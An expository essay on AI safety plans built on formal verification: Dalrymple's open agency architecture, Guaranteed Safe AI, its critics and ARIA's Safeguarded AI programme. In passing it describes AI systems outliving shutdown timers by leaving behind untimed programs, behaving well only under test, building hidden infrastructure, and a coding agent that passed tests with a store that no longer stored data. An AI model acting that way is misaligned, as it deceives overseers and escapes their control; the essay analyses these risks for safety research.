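Dalrymple calls his models "infra-Bayesian", after a theory that the researcher Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, but explains that he mostly means credal sets, which mathematicians have reinvented several times. According to Kolly and Segerie, Kosoy claims that only three people in the world completely understand her series of posts on the full theory. This is a difficulty for a project that needs experts from many fields to check the model.

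The width of the set matters because a narrow set may leave out the possibility that makes a policy dangerous. But if the ministry includes every river anyone can imagine, the chance of a flood can be anything up to 1, and no site passes. A commenter on Dalrymple's post thought much of the plan's success depended on finding a width in between, and wanted to see a toy example in which only mild policies passed. The commenter reported that Dalrymple agreed and had this on his list to demonstrate.

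### Planning, checking and choosing

The planner trains policies by trial and error inside the model, so the checker has to cover situations that never came up in training. Suppose a policy controls a heated tank, and the pressure must stay below 10 bar at any room temperature from 0 to 40 degrees. The checker calculates a pessimistic upper limit of 14 bar for the whole range. The true maximum could still be below 10 bar, so the checker splits the range in two. Between 0 and 20 degrees the limit is 8 bar, so the policy is safe in that half. The checker keeps splitting the other half until it has either proved every piece safe or found a temperature, say 38 degrees, at which the pressure actually exceeds 10 bar. The developers can then retrain the policy on that failure.

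In branch and bound, untrusted AI systems only guess which piece of the problem to split next, so a bad guess just slows the search.

Dalrymple argues that model checking can also deal with policies that have learned the wrong goal. If a proof covers everything a policy might do, people don't need to know which goal the policy learned. The proof covers the whole neural network, including the parts that nobody can interpret. These guarantees hold only relative to the model of the world and the stated conditions.

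Several policies may pass, and stakeholders will prefer different ones. A bargaining program calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and selects one for which no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The stakeholders then read reports on the selected policy and on what would probably happen without it, and decide together whether to deploy it, perhaps by a weighted vote. Kolly and Segerie expected this to be politically hard. Somebody has to decide whether the stakeholders are countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much each counts.

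Once people deploy the top-level policy, it makes broad decisions and hands detailed work, such as moving a robot arm or talking to a patient, to short-lived policies. Each short-lived policy trains in a detailed simulation of its own small part of the world. Kolly and Segerie give example time limits of a minute for a short-lived policy and a week for the top-level policy, although Dalrymple's post suggests that the founders might allow the top-level policy decades. If the top-level policy malfunctions, people can delete it and repeat the earlier stages.

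### The four hypotheses

Dalrymple named four hypotheses that the plan depends on. He thought that if any of them were false, people would find out before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe.

The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people can build a world model accurate enough for the job and still understand all of it, as they understand existing science. Kolly and Segerie explain that the model doesn't need to go below the level of quantum chemistry, because a policy that passed the checks would be too cautious to interfere with risky physics experiments. Dalrymple expected the model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found this very implausible and doubted that anyone could use the plan to run even one provably safe robot factory. The hypothesis would be false if every model simple enough to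 understand got important events wrong, with the truth outside its credal set. It would also be false if the accurate models took too much computing to plan with.

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people can write down conditions they understand that would make an existential catastrophe unlikely if a policy met them. Dalrymple compares this to protecting someone's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, which requires no understanding of music. Chris Lakin's *Safety First* (2024) presents the idea as a way to separate avoiding disaster from getting everything people want. The post consists mostly of quotations from Dalrymple, who endorsed it in a comment.

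His main candidate for such a condition was respect for boundaries. A boundary is the layer through which a person or other system interacts with its surroundings. In a comment on *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, he called this idea his current best hope for deontic sufficiency. A policy that respects boundaries would not shoot or infect anyone, but it probably could not cure cancer, because a tumour is inside the patient's boundary.

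A commenter on Lakin's post thought that anyone with enough control over an AI to stop it from killing everybody could also tell it to avoid whatever its language model classifies as a bad idea, since language models are trained on a vast amount of text about what people like. This seems a sensible extra precaution, but it would be very hard to prove anything about which ideas a language model will classify as bad.

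I find the time limits more worrying. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. They warn that relying on such conditions for decades could be risky, yet Dalrymple's post allows for decades. Deontic sufficiency would be false if the elicitors could always find another disaster that met every condition, or if conditions strict enough to prevent all disasters also ruled out every useful policy.

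The third hypothesis is that model checking will become feasible soon enough for policies capable enough to matter. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But researchers had verified policies trained by trial and error only in simple environments. The hypothesis would be false if the work needed to check a policy grew with the size of the policy and its world faster than AI assistance could reduce it. Researchers can start to test this on small problems without waiting for a model of the whole world.

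Finally, Dalrymple needs time-bounded optimisation: developers must be able to train a system that performs well until a deadline and does not entrench itself beyond it. He was fairly confident about this one. Suppose a task earns between 0 and 100 points, and the system loses 10,000 points if it is still running at the deadline. If q is the chance that it is still running, its expected score is at most

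100 − 10,000q

This falls below 0 once q exceeds 0.01. A system that can reliably shut itself down can guarantee itself at least 0 points, so the best policy leaves at most a 1 per cent chance that it is still running. Dalrymple calls this a shutdown timer, not a shutdown button, because people cannot use it to stop the system early. The system might also shut down on time but leave behind a second program that has no timer. The hypothesis would be false if capable systems trained this way repeatedly ran past their shutdown time or found ways to make their influence outlast them.

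Dalrymple's claim that failure would only mean a flop is convincing for model checking, because nobody deploys the policy without a proof. It is less convincing for the world model and the conditions. If the model omits something important, the checker can still produce a valid proof about that incomplete model, and people may not discover the omission until the policy is running.

### What Dalrymple took from Drexler

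The modellers and elicitors are services in Drexler's sense, since each does a particular job for the people running the project, and Dalrymple calls them AI services. The policies also resemble services because they have narrow tasks and strict time limits. Dalrymple replaces Drexler's pool of competing plans with a formal search for policies, and much of the critics' informal evaluation with model checking. People still make the final choice, with the help of the bargaining program.

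In an open agency, officials read the plan. The biggest change in Dalrymple's design is that people instead read the world model and the conditions, and leave the policy to the checker. He thought that people could fully understand a world model but not a good policy, just as the rules of Go are simple but nobody fully understands how the best Go programs play.

This spares people from judging a plan too complicated to understand, but they have to understand an enormous model instead. Dalrymple found it encouraging that Google's code runs to several billion lines and that, by his account, at least three people have reviewed each one. He also warned that reading a language model's explanation is no substitute for understanding the formal text, because such explanations are often untrue.

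### Soares's objection

Soares published his objection to services on 12 July 2022, five months before Dalrymple's plan. He argued that the services would either be too weak to matter or include one that posed the whole alignment problem.

Soares mainly used "the hard parts" to mean what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects an AI system's abilities to suddenly start working in many new areas, but the training that kept its behaviour acceptable not to carry over. He compares this to humans, who evolved to have offspring and then invented birth control. If he is right, a service's good behaviour today is little evidence of how a much more capable version will behave.

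Soares also thought AI systems that were not divided into services would rapidly gain abilities and end the world before people and their services could save it. He therefore saw Drexler as trying to avoid the central problem instead of solving it.

Dalrymple expected the objection and answered it in the comments under his post. He accepted that one part of his design, the planner, would contain the dangerous intelligence. Formal specifications and model checking are supposed to keep the planner pursuing the right objective. He did not mind being accused of avoiding the problem, if the problem is to build a system that humanity would happily defer to forever. He wrote that people would eventually need something more ambitious, but that he was offering a compromise because time was short and theory had not progressed enough.

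One commenter thought that this made the central problem sound harder than it is. The commenter saw the problem as building a system that gains enough new understanding for some impressive real-world task without killing people, and thought that AI services would already be gaining such understanding while they built the world model. Dalrymple replied that the modellers would mostly consolidate existing science. He thought that the plan needed faster-than-human ingenuity for engineering, which is the planner's job.

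Dalrymple's reply does answer Soares, because it identifies the dangerous part and what will control it. But it relies on the modellers being fairly harmless. Kolly and Segerie describe them as language models close to general AI, and the modellers start work before anyone has a specification to check them against. Human reviewers would have to notice if a modeller deliberately left something out.

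The planner would also be very good at finding mistakes in the model. Suppose the factory model omits that a cheap sealant gives off poisonous fumes. A planner minimizing cost will choose the sealant and skip the ventilation, even if it intends no harm, and the checker will find nothing wrong. Another commenter described this as adversarial pressure on the theorem, and the pressure grows as the planner improves. A credal set helps only if it includes a world in which the sealant is poisonous.

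Drexler also replied in that thread that the objection rests on confusing the services model with his argument about collusion, which does not assume that anyone must limit the intelligence of the parts. He attributed the objection to a language model's imitation of Soares, which also appears there, but the words he was answering come from Soares's own post. His reply answers the charge that the services must be too weak to matter, but it does little about the other half of the objection, because Soares expects a superintelligent part to contain the whole alignment problem. Drexler has to rely on the other parts to keep that part in check.

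Soares was less critical of Dalrymple's plan than of AI services in general. Kolly and Segerie quote him as sceptical that its technical hopes would be realised, but he thought the plan might be feasible if they were.

### Attempts to develop the plan

Kolly and Segerie's post includes an ambitious roadmap, largely in Dalrymple's words. Researchers would run the first experiments in the third quarter of 2023, and AI companies would start projects by the end of that year. The companies would formally commit to more investment in late 2024 or 2025, and an international consortium would follow by 2029. Kolly and Segerie believed that the main AI companies would have to agree to stop developing larger models for at least a year. They called the plan crazy, but thought an unorthodox plan was better than no plan.

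Turan, Collins and colleagues, in *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (2023), proposed starting with much smaller problems, such as dividing up grants or a city's budget. Dalrymple was a contributor. In the simplest version, the world model is a council of experts who write down the outcomes they expect from each option. GPT-4 translates a description of the decision into variables and constraints that ordinary optimisation software can handle.

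To reach a group decision, Turan and colleagues favoured Nash bargaining, for which Dalrymple had already written some code for two people. The program looks for the decision that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the decision to each person, and d₁ and d₂ are what they can expect if they fail to agree. In Dalrymple's version, failure means that one of them, picked at random, decides alone. Suppose two officials each value their own project at 10 and the other's at 0. Without agreement, each can expect 5. A joint project worth 7 to both of them gives 2 × 2 = 4, while either official's own project would leave the other with less than 5, so the program recommends the joint one.

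A city could use such a tool soon, and the researchers could learn from its mistakes. But the first version includes no proof that a decision is safe, and Turan and colleagues left model checking and time limits to separate projects. A successful prototype would show that the modelling and bargaining stages can help people make decisions, but it would not test the hypotheses about model checking and time limits.

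LessWrong also lists the Gaia Network, a proposal from 20 December 2023 for a more gradual route to the same goal. Many organisations would publish their own models of what they know best, such as a particular farm, and link them like web pages. Models of the same thing could compete, and users would prefer those that predicted best. The designers had tried some of these ideas in a prototype for land use and agriculture, which combined reports from farming projects with satellite data. The proposal did not require formal proofs, although the designers hoped to add more formal methods later.

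Users of a farm's model can check it against each harvest and soon discover if it is wrong. Nobody can check a model of a global catastrophe against several earlier catastrophes. The Gaia Network would therefore correct itself best on ordinary questions, whereas Dalrymple wanted proofs mainly for cases in which learning from mistakes would be too dangerous.

One of the two people who wrote *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* later reviewed the roadmap. He found that Dalrymple had done better than expected at building support and winning funding, but that most of the early experiments had not happened. He singled out the absence of an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a version of the video game meant to demonstrate the approach. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year had no idea what this could mean, and said that Kosoy could not guess either. The reviewer called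 the lack of prototypes his main reason for not recommending more designs of this kind to policymakers.

In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to his original post, calling it an early draft largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, his new research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He no longer uses "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name, though he still considers Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

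## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

Other researchers also wanted proofs about a model of the world. At the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark realised how similar their research plans were, and they later wrote a paper with thirteen others. That paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which its developers produce from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

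The researchers begin with the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none is left, and a system that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. The researchers compare this with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

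### The three components

The world model describes how the system's actions affect the world. The safety specification states which effects people will accept, in the terms of the world model. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model, and produces evidence that other people can audit.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version. A policy π takes everything the system has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The other parts are

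m(state, action) = a set of probability distributions over what happens next

φ(π, m) = a number from 0 to 1 that scores the policy under the model

V(π, m) = the verifier's estimate of φ(π, m), which may be a range

The system qualifies if V(π, m) falls within the permitted limits, which society should ideally choose through collective deliberation. For example, φ might be the highest probability of an explosion at a chemical plant, with a limit of one in a million. The model m returns a set of distributions, which can be a credal set like those in Dalrymple's earlier plan.

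The model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where possible. Suppose a robot shares a hospital corridor with a nurse. Nobody can predict exactly where she will walk, so the model might allow her to go in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The verifier then has to show that the robot avoids her whatever she does. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that was both accurate and readable. But the robot may then have to stop whenever anybody comes near.

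A safety specification also differs from an ordinary goal because the system must be able to satisfy it completely. Once it has done so, it gains nothing by optimising further. This is close to Drexler's argument for bounded tasks, although the paper does not credit him.

Some specifications need a definition of harm, and an appendix to the paper offers one. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default value that people would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and another action would have led to a better one. Suppose the default is 0.8. A drug that leaves a patient at 0.5 causes harm if she would have been at 0.8 without it. But if a surgeon leaves a patient at 0.5 and every alternative would have left him at 0.3, the surgeon has caused no harm. Somebody still has to choose the default and the values and build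 them into a realistic model, which the researchers acknowledge is very difficult.

The verifier requires less trust than the world model or the specification, because the program that checks a formal proof can be only a few hundred lines long. People can inspect that program even if they don't understand the AI system or the proof.

### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would give if they worked.

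| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | None |
| 1 | Black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, which developers test against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
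| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written rules that people have audited part by part | Automated attacks that also use its internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Testing that would cover every input if it ran forever |
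| 7 | | Everything people might want in any context | Levels 5 and 6 together |
| 8 | | | Level 7 with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A level 9 proof that people can read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The researchers consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, since a simple program can check them.

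Developers can mix levels within one system, perhaps using precise physics for its sensors and a much looser model of the people around it. But a high level in one column does not make up for a low one in another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator concerns a program that nobody understands, and it applies to the real world only as far as the simulator is accurate.

### A ten-step example

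Suppose the health ministry ships vaccines in a refrigerated container, and a controller adjusts the cooling ten times on each journey. The ministry will accept at most a 1 per cent chance that a shipment spoils. The world model covers the weather, the cooling unit and the backup generator. For each policy, the verifier calculates the highest chance of failure at any step, whatever happened at earlier steps.

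Under the model, policy A fails at most 0.3 per cent of the time at each step. Over ten steps, the worst case is

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0296

or 2.96 per cent, so the ministry refuses it. Policy A may actually be safe enough, because 0.3 per cent is only an upper limit, but nobody has shown that it is.

Policy B fails at most 0.08 per cent of the time at each step. Its worst case is

1 − (1 − 0.0008)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0080

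or 0.80 per cent, so it passes.

Now suppose the engineers measured how reliably the generator starts in spring, and it starts less reliably in summer. The real failure rate of policy B turns out to be 0.2 per cent per step. The real risk is then

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0198

or 1.98 per cent, nearly twice what the ministry agreed to. Nobody made a mistake in the proof. It established that policy B stays under 1 per cent if the model is right, and the model was wrong about the generator.

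Dalrymple and colleagues do allow for this. They point out that if the model goes wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification under the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. Policy B also has its own failure rate, so for the ministry the condition becomes

(1 − 0.0008)¹⁰ × (1 − ε)¹⁰ ≥ 0.99

This requires ε to be no more than about 0.0002, so the model can go wrong in at most one step in 5,000. To be 95 per cent confident of that from observation alone, the ministry would have to watch about 1,500 summer journeys, or 15,000 steps, without the model going wrong once.

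So the ministry still has to test, but it tests the model instead of the policy. This can save a lot of work because the ministry can reuse a well-tested model to check the next policy, provided the new policy doesn't take the container into conditions that nobody has observed. Dalrymple and colleagues count on such savings to make developers less tempted to skip safety work.

### The gap between the model and the world

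Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this gap makes formal verification unworkable against the threats people worry about most. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to 40.

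He expects biology to be much harder. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes, while a body has some 36 trillion cells. The modeller would also need data about the particular body. When Google scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

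A commenter on Dickson's post called this a straw man, since the proposal was to check much narrower questions. A machine that provably won't make certain known pathogens only has to compare each order with a list, without simulating anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues propose such a machine, but they also propose an AI "bioengineering agent" that would verify whether the risk of harmful use of any given sequence stays below a limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson's objection to the agent is sound, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom the paper thanks for his contributions, agrees. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says modelling of this kind would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

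Dickson also claims that supporters mostly hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñé replies that in the 2024 paper the risk only has to be quantifiable, and the specification itself can include probabilities. He is right about the paper, but this doesn't answer the main objection, because policy B broke the ministry's limit even though that limit was 1 per cent rather than zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They gave three replies:

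1. The model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where people know less.
2. An AI system can only carry out a complicated plan to take over the world if the world is predictable enough for planning, so an accurate enough model must be possible.
3. Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The third reply is good. If the ministry had relied on tests alone, it would also have assumed that summer was like spring, perhaps without noticing. With a written model, an engineer can find the line about the generator and ask where the number came from.

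The second is weaker than it looks. A dangerous system's ability to plan would show that some accurate model exists, probably inside the system, but not that people could read it or a verifier could use it. A planner also needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out every way a policy could fail.

### Designing things so that people can verify them

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points in the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. But he argued that nobody needs to verify existing systems, because engineers can design new ones whose safety is provable. Theorists have shown that no method can predict what every possible program will do, but a programmer can still write a particular program so that it is easy to check.

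Omohundro added that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary human experience. This started a long argument about whether the freezing of water could be derived from that theory. One side said it could be, with unlimited computing power. The other said that in practice scientists use different approximations for each problem and choose them by experiment. Both can be right, but a verifier has to work with the approximations. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

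Another commenter drew a more useful distinction between proving that software resists attack and proving that it will never harm anything else. A programmer can plausibly prove that her software resists attack, because she controls it and can say what it should do. Proving that it will never cause harm is much harder. Her program might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody's database server. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every system the program might ever contact, including undiscovered bugs.

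Omohundro said in reply to a related question that he was mainly concerned with protecting infrastructure against AI attacks. He wanted software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and controls on the computers that AI systems run on. This is much more achievable than proving that an AI system is safe, but a commenter observed that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure, where none of the verified controls would apply. Omohundro thought this could be a huge problem. His final arrangement would require all AI systems to run on one proven infrastructure, and he expected the period before that to be the most dangerous.

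The dispute continued in the comments on the supporters' later reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One commenter asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, since the supporters wanted their approach to handle AI systems able to exploit it. A model can easily include an upper limit on how fast the nurse in the corridor can walk, but nobody knows how to set a limit on what a very persuasive system might convince her to do. If the model assumes she could be convinced to do anything, no system that talks to her can pass verification.

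A critic there also called it "risible" to claim that people could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. He liked the supporters' plan to monitor systems while they run, but thought monitoring would be pointless if they really had a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", which suggests more than a conditional proof can offer. Monitoring is useful because the proof is conditional. If the ministry's generator keeps failing to start, a monitor can detect that the model is wrong and switch the container to a simpler backup controller.

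### Later academic criticism

Software engineers have run into the same gap with AI programming agents. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them when asked.

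Krentsel and colleagues distinguish two mistakes here. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, which they call a requirement gap. The test conditions also differed from real use, which they call a model gap. A formal proof can establish that a program meets its written requirements under every condition in the model, which the researchers consider valuable. But it would have fixed neither mistake, because the agent's trick was consistent with both the written requirements and the model.

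They argue that people can generally never certify that these gaps are closed in a changing world, because people don't know all their own requirements until they see something go wrong. For example, nobody would think to write down that a store has to store things. They propose continually comparing the deployed system with what people want, and correcting the requirements and the model as problems appear. This works well for a database but, like the Gaia Network, it gives less assurance if the first problem is a catastrophe.

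*Epistemic Traps* (2026) criticises the definition of guaranteed safe AI directly, for leaving out the limits of the agent's knowledge and for being static. The alternative definition there concerns what a system does in the long run. The system counts as safe if

B ∩ U = ∅

where B contains the behaviours that can persist while the system keeps learning and choosing what seems best under its own, possibly mistaken, view of the world. U contains the unsafe behaviours, such as deception, and the condition is that the two sets have nothing in common.

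The first criticism goes too far, since the 2024 definition allows sets of models and the paper recommends monitoring for signs that a model is wrong. The second is partly right. In the formal definition, a policy responds to its whole history, so a learning system can count as a policy, but the proof would then have to cover everything it might learn. Developers would find it much easier to verify a frozen version and repeat the verification after each update. Drexler had recommended keeping learning separate from use for a similar reason.

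### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple started the programme, which has been running since mid-2024. He described it to ARIA as a way of using general-purpose AI to build specialised systems with guarantees for high-risk work.

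In the original plan, a powerful AI system would propose an action or a design for a controller, and a gatekeeper would let it through only after verifying that it met the specification under the world model. ARIA divided the work into three technical areas: one to build the mathematical languages and software, a second to develop the AI, and a third to test the result in applications such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The programme's founders hoped that successful examples would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

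ARIA began moving away from the second area late in 2025, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the AI, after paying up to five teams to prepare proposals. It cancelled the award and put the money into the first area. It also made cybersecurity its main application and dropped the second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, although teams from the first round could finish their work.

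Dalrymple decided to become the programme's technical advisor. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start and had contributed to the 2024 paper, replaced him as director.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a new programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA adds on its own page that events had disproved the idea that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The gatekeeper was supposed to be a much safer way to use powerful AI than a general chat service, but that case is harder to make once the chat service exists.

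None of these reasons is that gatekeepers don't work, and the idea still hasn't had a proper test because ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have built the AI for one. The programme's original thesis was about how people could safely use an AI system they did not trust, while the new one is mainly about how AI can help people build software and infrastructure that withstand attack. This new aim is close to Omohundro's position, and it avoids many of Dickson's objections because programmers can describe software much more exactly than anyone can describe a human body.

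Ammann wants the first area to produce tools that large numbers of AI agents can use at once. One of them is a kind of database for models and proofs, in which the software can refuse to store a claim unless a proof comes with it. Another is support for certificates, which are short mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function. Suppose a controller halves a temperature error x at every step. The function

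L(x) = x²

is positive whenever there is an error, and it shrinks at every step because L(x/2) = x²/4. This proves that the error dies away, and anyone can check it in a line. It may be very hard to find such a function for a neural network that controls a power grid, so Ammann wants AI systems to search for it and a small trusted program to check what they find.

Ammann also lists among the programme's open questions a problem that Dickson had raised, which is how anyone can know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them. Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped that proofs would help rival countries and companies cooperate, since each could check the other's proofs without much trust. Dickson answered that a chatbot's user cannot tell whether the system at the other end is the one in the proof, and he expected that people would need continuous physical inspections. Ammann's other open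 questions include how to decide which risks are acceptable and whose preferences count.

By September 2026, ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite teams to build security software whose most important properties have machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner tries to break what they produce. The first round of applications closes on 31 October, and ARIA plans to tell applicants the result on 30 November. The programme ends in 2027.

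### What people have built

The strongest evidence for verified software is older than the programme. Ammann cites HACMS, a project by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which attackers tried for a long time to break into systems built on verified components, including seL4, the small core of an operating system. The components withstood the attacks, even on a helicopter that could carry a crew. But the effort of proving software correct has generally grown quickly with the software's size, which is why Ammann thinks AI could make a big difference.

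ARIA's showcase is a project on medicine supplies by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models, and identified the most promising uses for verified AI. It is now building and testing tools with industrial partners. The project is useful preparation and tackles the modelling that Dickson considered hardest, but it is not yet evidence that a guarantee holds in a real supply chain.

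In the more recent *Algebraic World Model* (October 2026), an AI system builds the model itself. It explores an unfamiliar environment, works out rules for how the environment behaves, and writes them in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing definitions and proofs that a small program can check. The system can then prove that some sequence of actions reaches a goal, or that no sequence does, including sequences it has never tried.

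Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models. This system helps with both, at least in the environments its developers tried, and they name broader environments as the next test. Its main advantage is that it separates errors in the proof from errors in the learned rules. If a prediction fails although the proof is correct, one of the rules must be wrong, and the developers can trace the failure to that rule and explore further. But the proofs hold only for the rules the system has learned, and a rule that fails in an unexplored situation will cause the same trouble as the ministry's generator.

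### What AI theorem proving changes

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026. He thought this would lead to a great many safety applications. The experts' forecast has been fairly accurate. In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, many of them with proofs in Lean.

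Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. In pure mathematics that is nearly all she has to check, because the definitions determine what the objects in the theorem are. An engineer also has to check whether the definitions match a real container and generator.

Better theorem proving would help with policy A. Perhaps its failure rate under the model is never more than 0.09 per cent per step, and the verifier's bound was 0.3 per cent only because its method was crude. A better proof would lower the ten-step worst case to 0.90 per cent, and the ministry could accept a policy it had needlessly refused. But no proof would help with policy B. Its real risk would still be 1.98 per cent, and the ministry would still believe it was below 1 per cent.

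If proofs become easier to produce, this problem could even get worse, because a planner that can try more policies is more likely to find one that exploits a gap in the model, as with the poisonous sealant in the factory. Ammann recognises part of this danger, writing that as proof search scales up, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which are what they most need to examine.

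Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI may also help by criticising proposed specifications and finding cases in which two of them disagree. A reviewer might learn a lot from a shipment that one specification accepts and the other rejects. She would still have to decide which was right, and she couldn't learn about the generator from either specification.

### Links to Drexler

The 2024 paper keeps a central idea of the services model, that people can get useful work from AI systems they don't trust if they limit the work and check it separately. The clearest example is a theorem-proving agent that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, which Drexler would call a service. It can only interact with a proof checker and add results to a library. It learns about mathematics and computer science but practically nothing about the rest of the world, and it can do little harm even if its aims are bad.

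*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* drops Drexler's informal way of specifying what people want. His models of human approval would rank near the bottom of the paper's scale for specifications. As in Dalrymple's earlier plan, formal checks replace much of the work of rival critics and human managers. Institutions no longer judge each plan, but they still have to set the limits and approve the model.

The paper's only stated link to Drexler is in its acknowledgements, where Dalrymple alone thanks him for the open agency model and describes it as separating specification, problem-solving and solution-checking. This describes Drexler's four roles rather loosely, but it shows which part of the idea Dalrymple found useful. Ammann's reading list for the 2026 thesis includes the 2024 paper and nothing by Drexler.

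## Structured systems whose plans and reasoning can be read

Most plans will never come with a proof, so people will have to judge them by reading them. In the 2019 report, Drexler claimed that people can understand what a system does even when its components are opaque. The health ministry may not know how a neural network forecasts vaccine demand, but it can know that the network takes in past orders, returns one number for each region, and is usually off by about 4 per cent. If every component's task is this clear, officials can follow the work from one component to the next without looking inside any of them.

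This works well for a forecast, which officials can compare with later orders. It works less well for a planner, which has to produce something new. A good record on past factories is only weak evidence about a plan for an unusual one, so people will want to see more of how the planner works.

### Three kinds of transparency

People use the word "transparency" for at least three properties of an AI system:

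- **Readable plans:** the system writes down what it proposes to do, and others judge the proposal before anyone acts on it.
- **Readable messages and memory:** the components exchange and store information in a form that people can follow.
- **Readable reasoning:** people can follow how a single model reached its answer, from the reasoning it writes out or from the activity inside its network.

A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a planner might write a clear plan after exchanging thousands of lists of numbers with a simulator.

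Drexler also writes about a different subject, "structured transparency", in which rivals show one another certain facts while keeping the rest secret. For example, two countries might let sensors in their data centres report how much computing power each training run uses, but nothing about the model. Such an agreement could work even if nobody could read any of the AI systems it covered. Drexler presented the idea as "Security without Dystopia" in a July 2024 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* connects it with commitments that rivals can verify and with calming arms races. *Large Knowledge Models* (Drexler, 2025) adds that it could greatly reduce the trade-off between security and privacy.

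### Readable plans from an unreadable process

In comments on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Drexler says that proposals need to be interpretable, but that this matters less for the process that develops them. He sees a strong case for letting models exchange messages that people may be unable to read while the models generate and test proposals. He points out that even human designers cannot work in natural language alone. A plan, by contrast, has to specify actions for somebody to take.

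He has also considered having AI systems translate the messages that other AI systems exchange. He thinks this is worth pursuing but unwise to rely on. He does not assume that writing the messages in English would make them understandable, because a message can look like ordinary language and still be impossible for people to interpret.

This position leaves out the model's internal activity. The commenter who wanted a closer technical comparison of agents and agencies thought developers must inspect that activity too.

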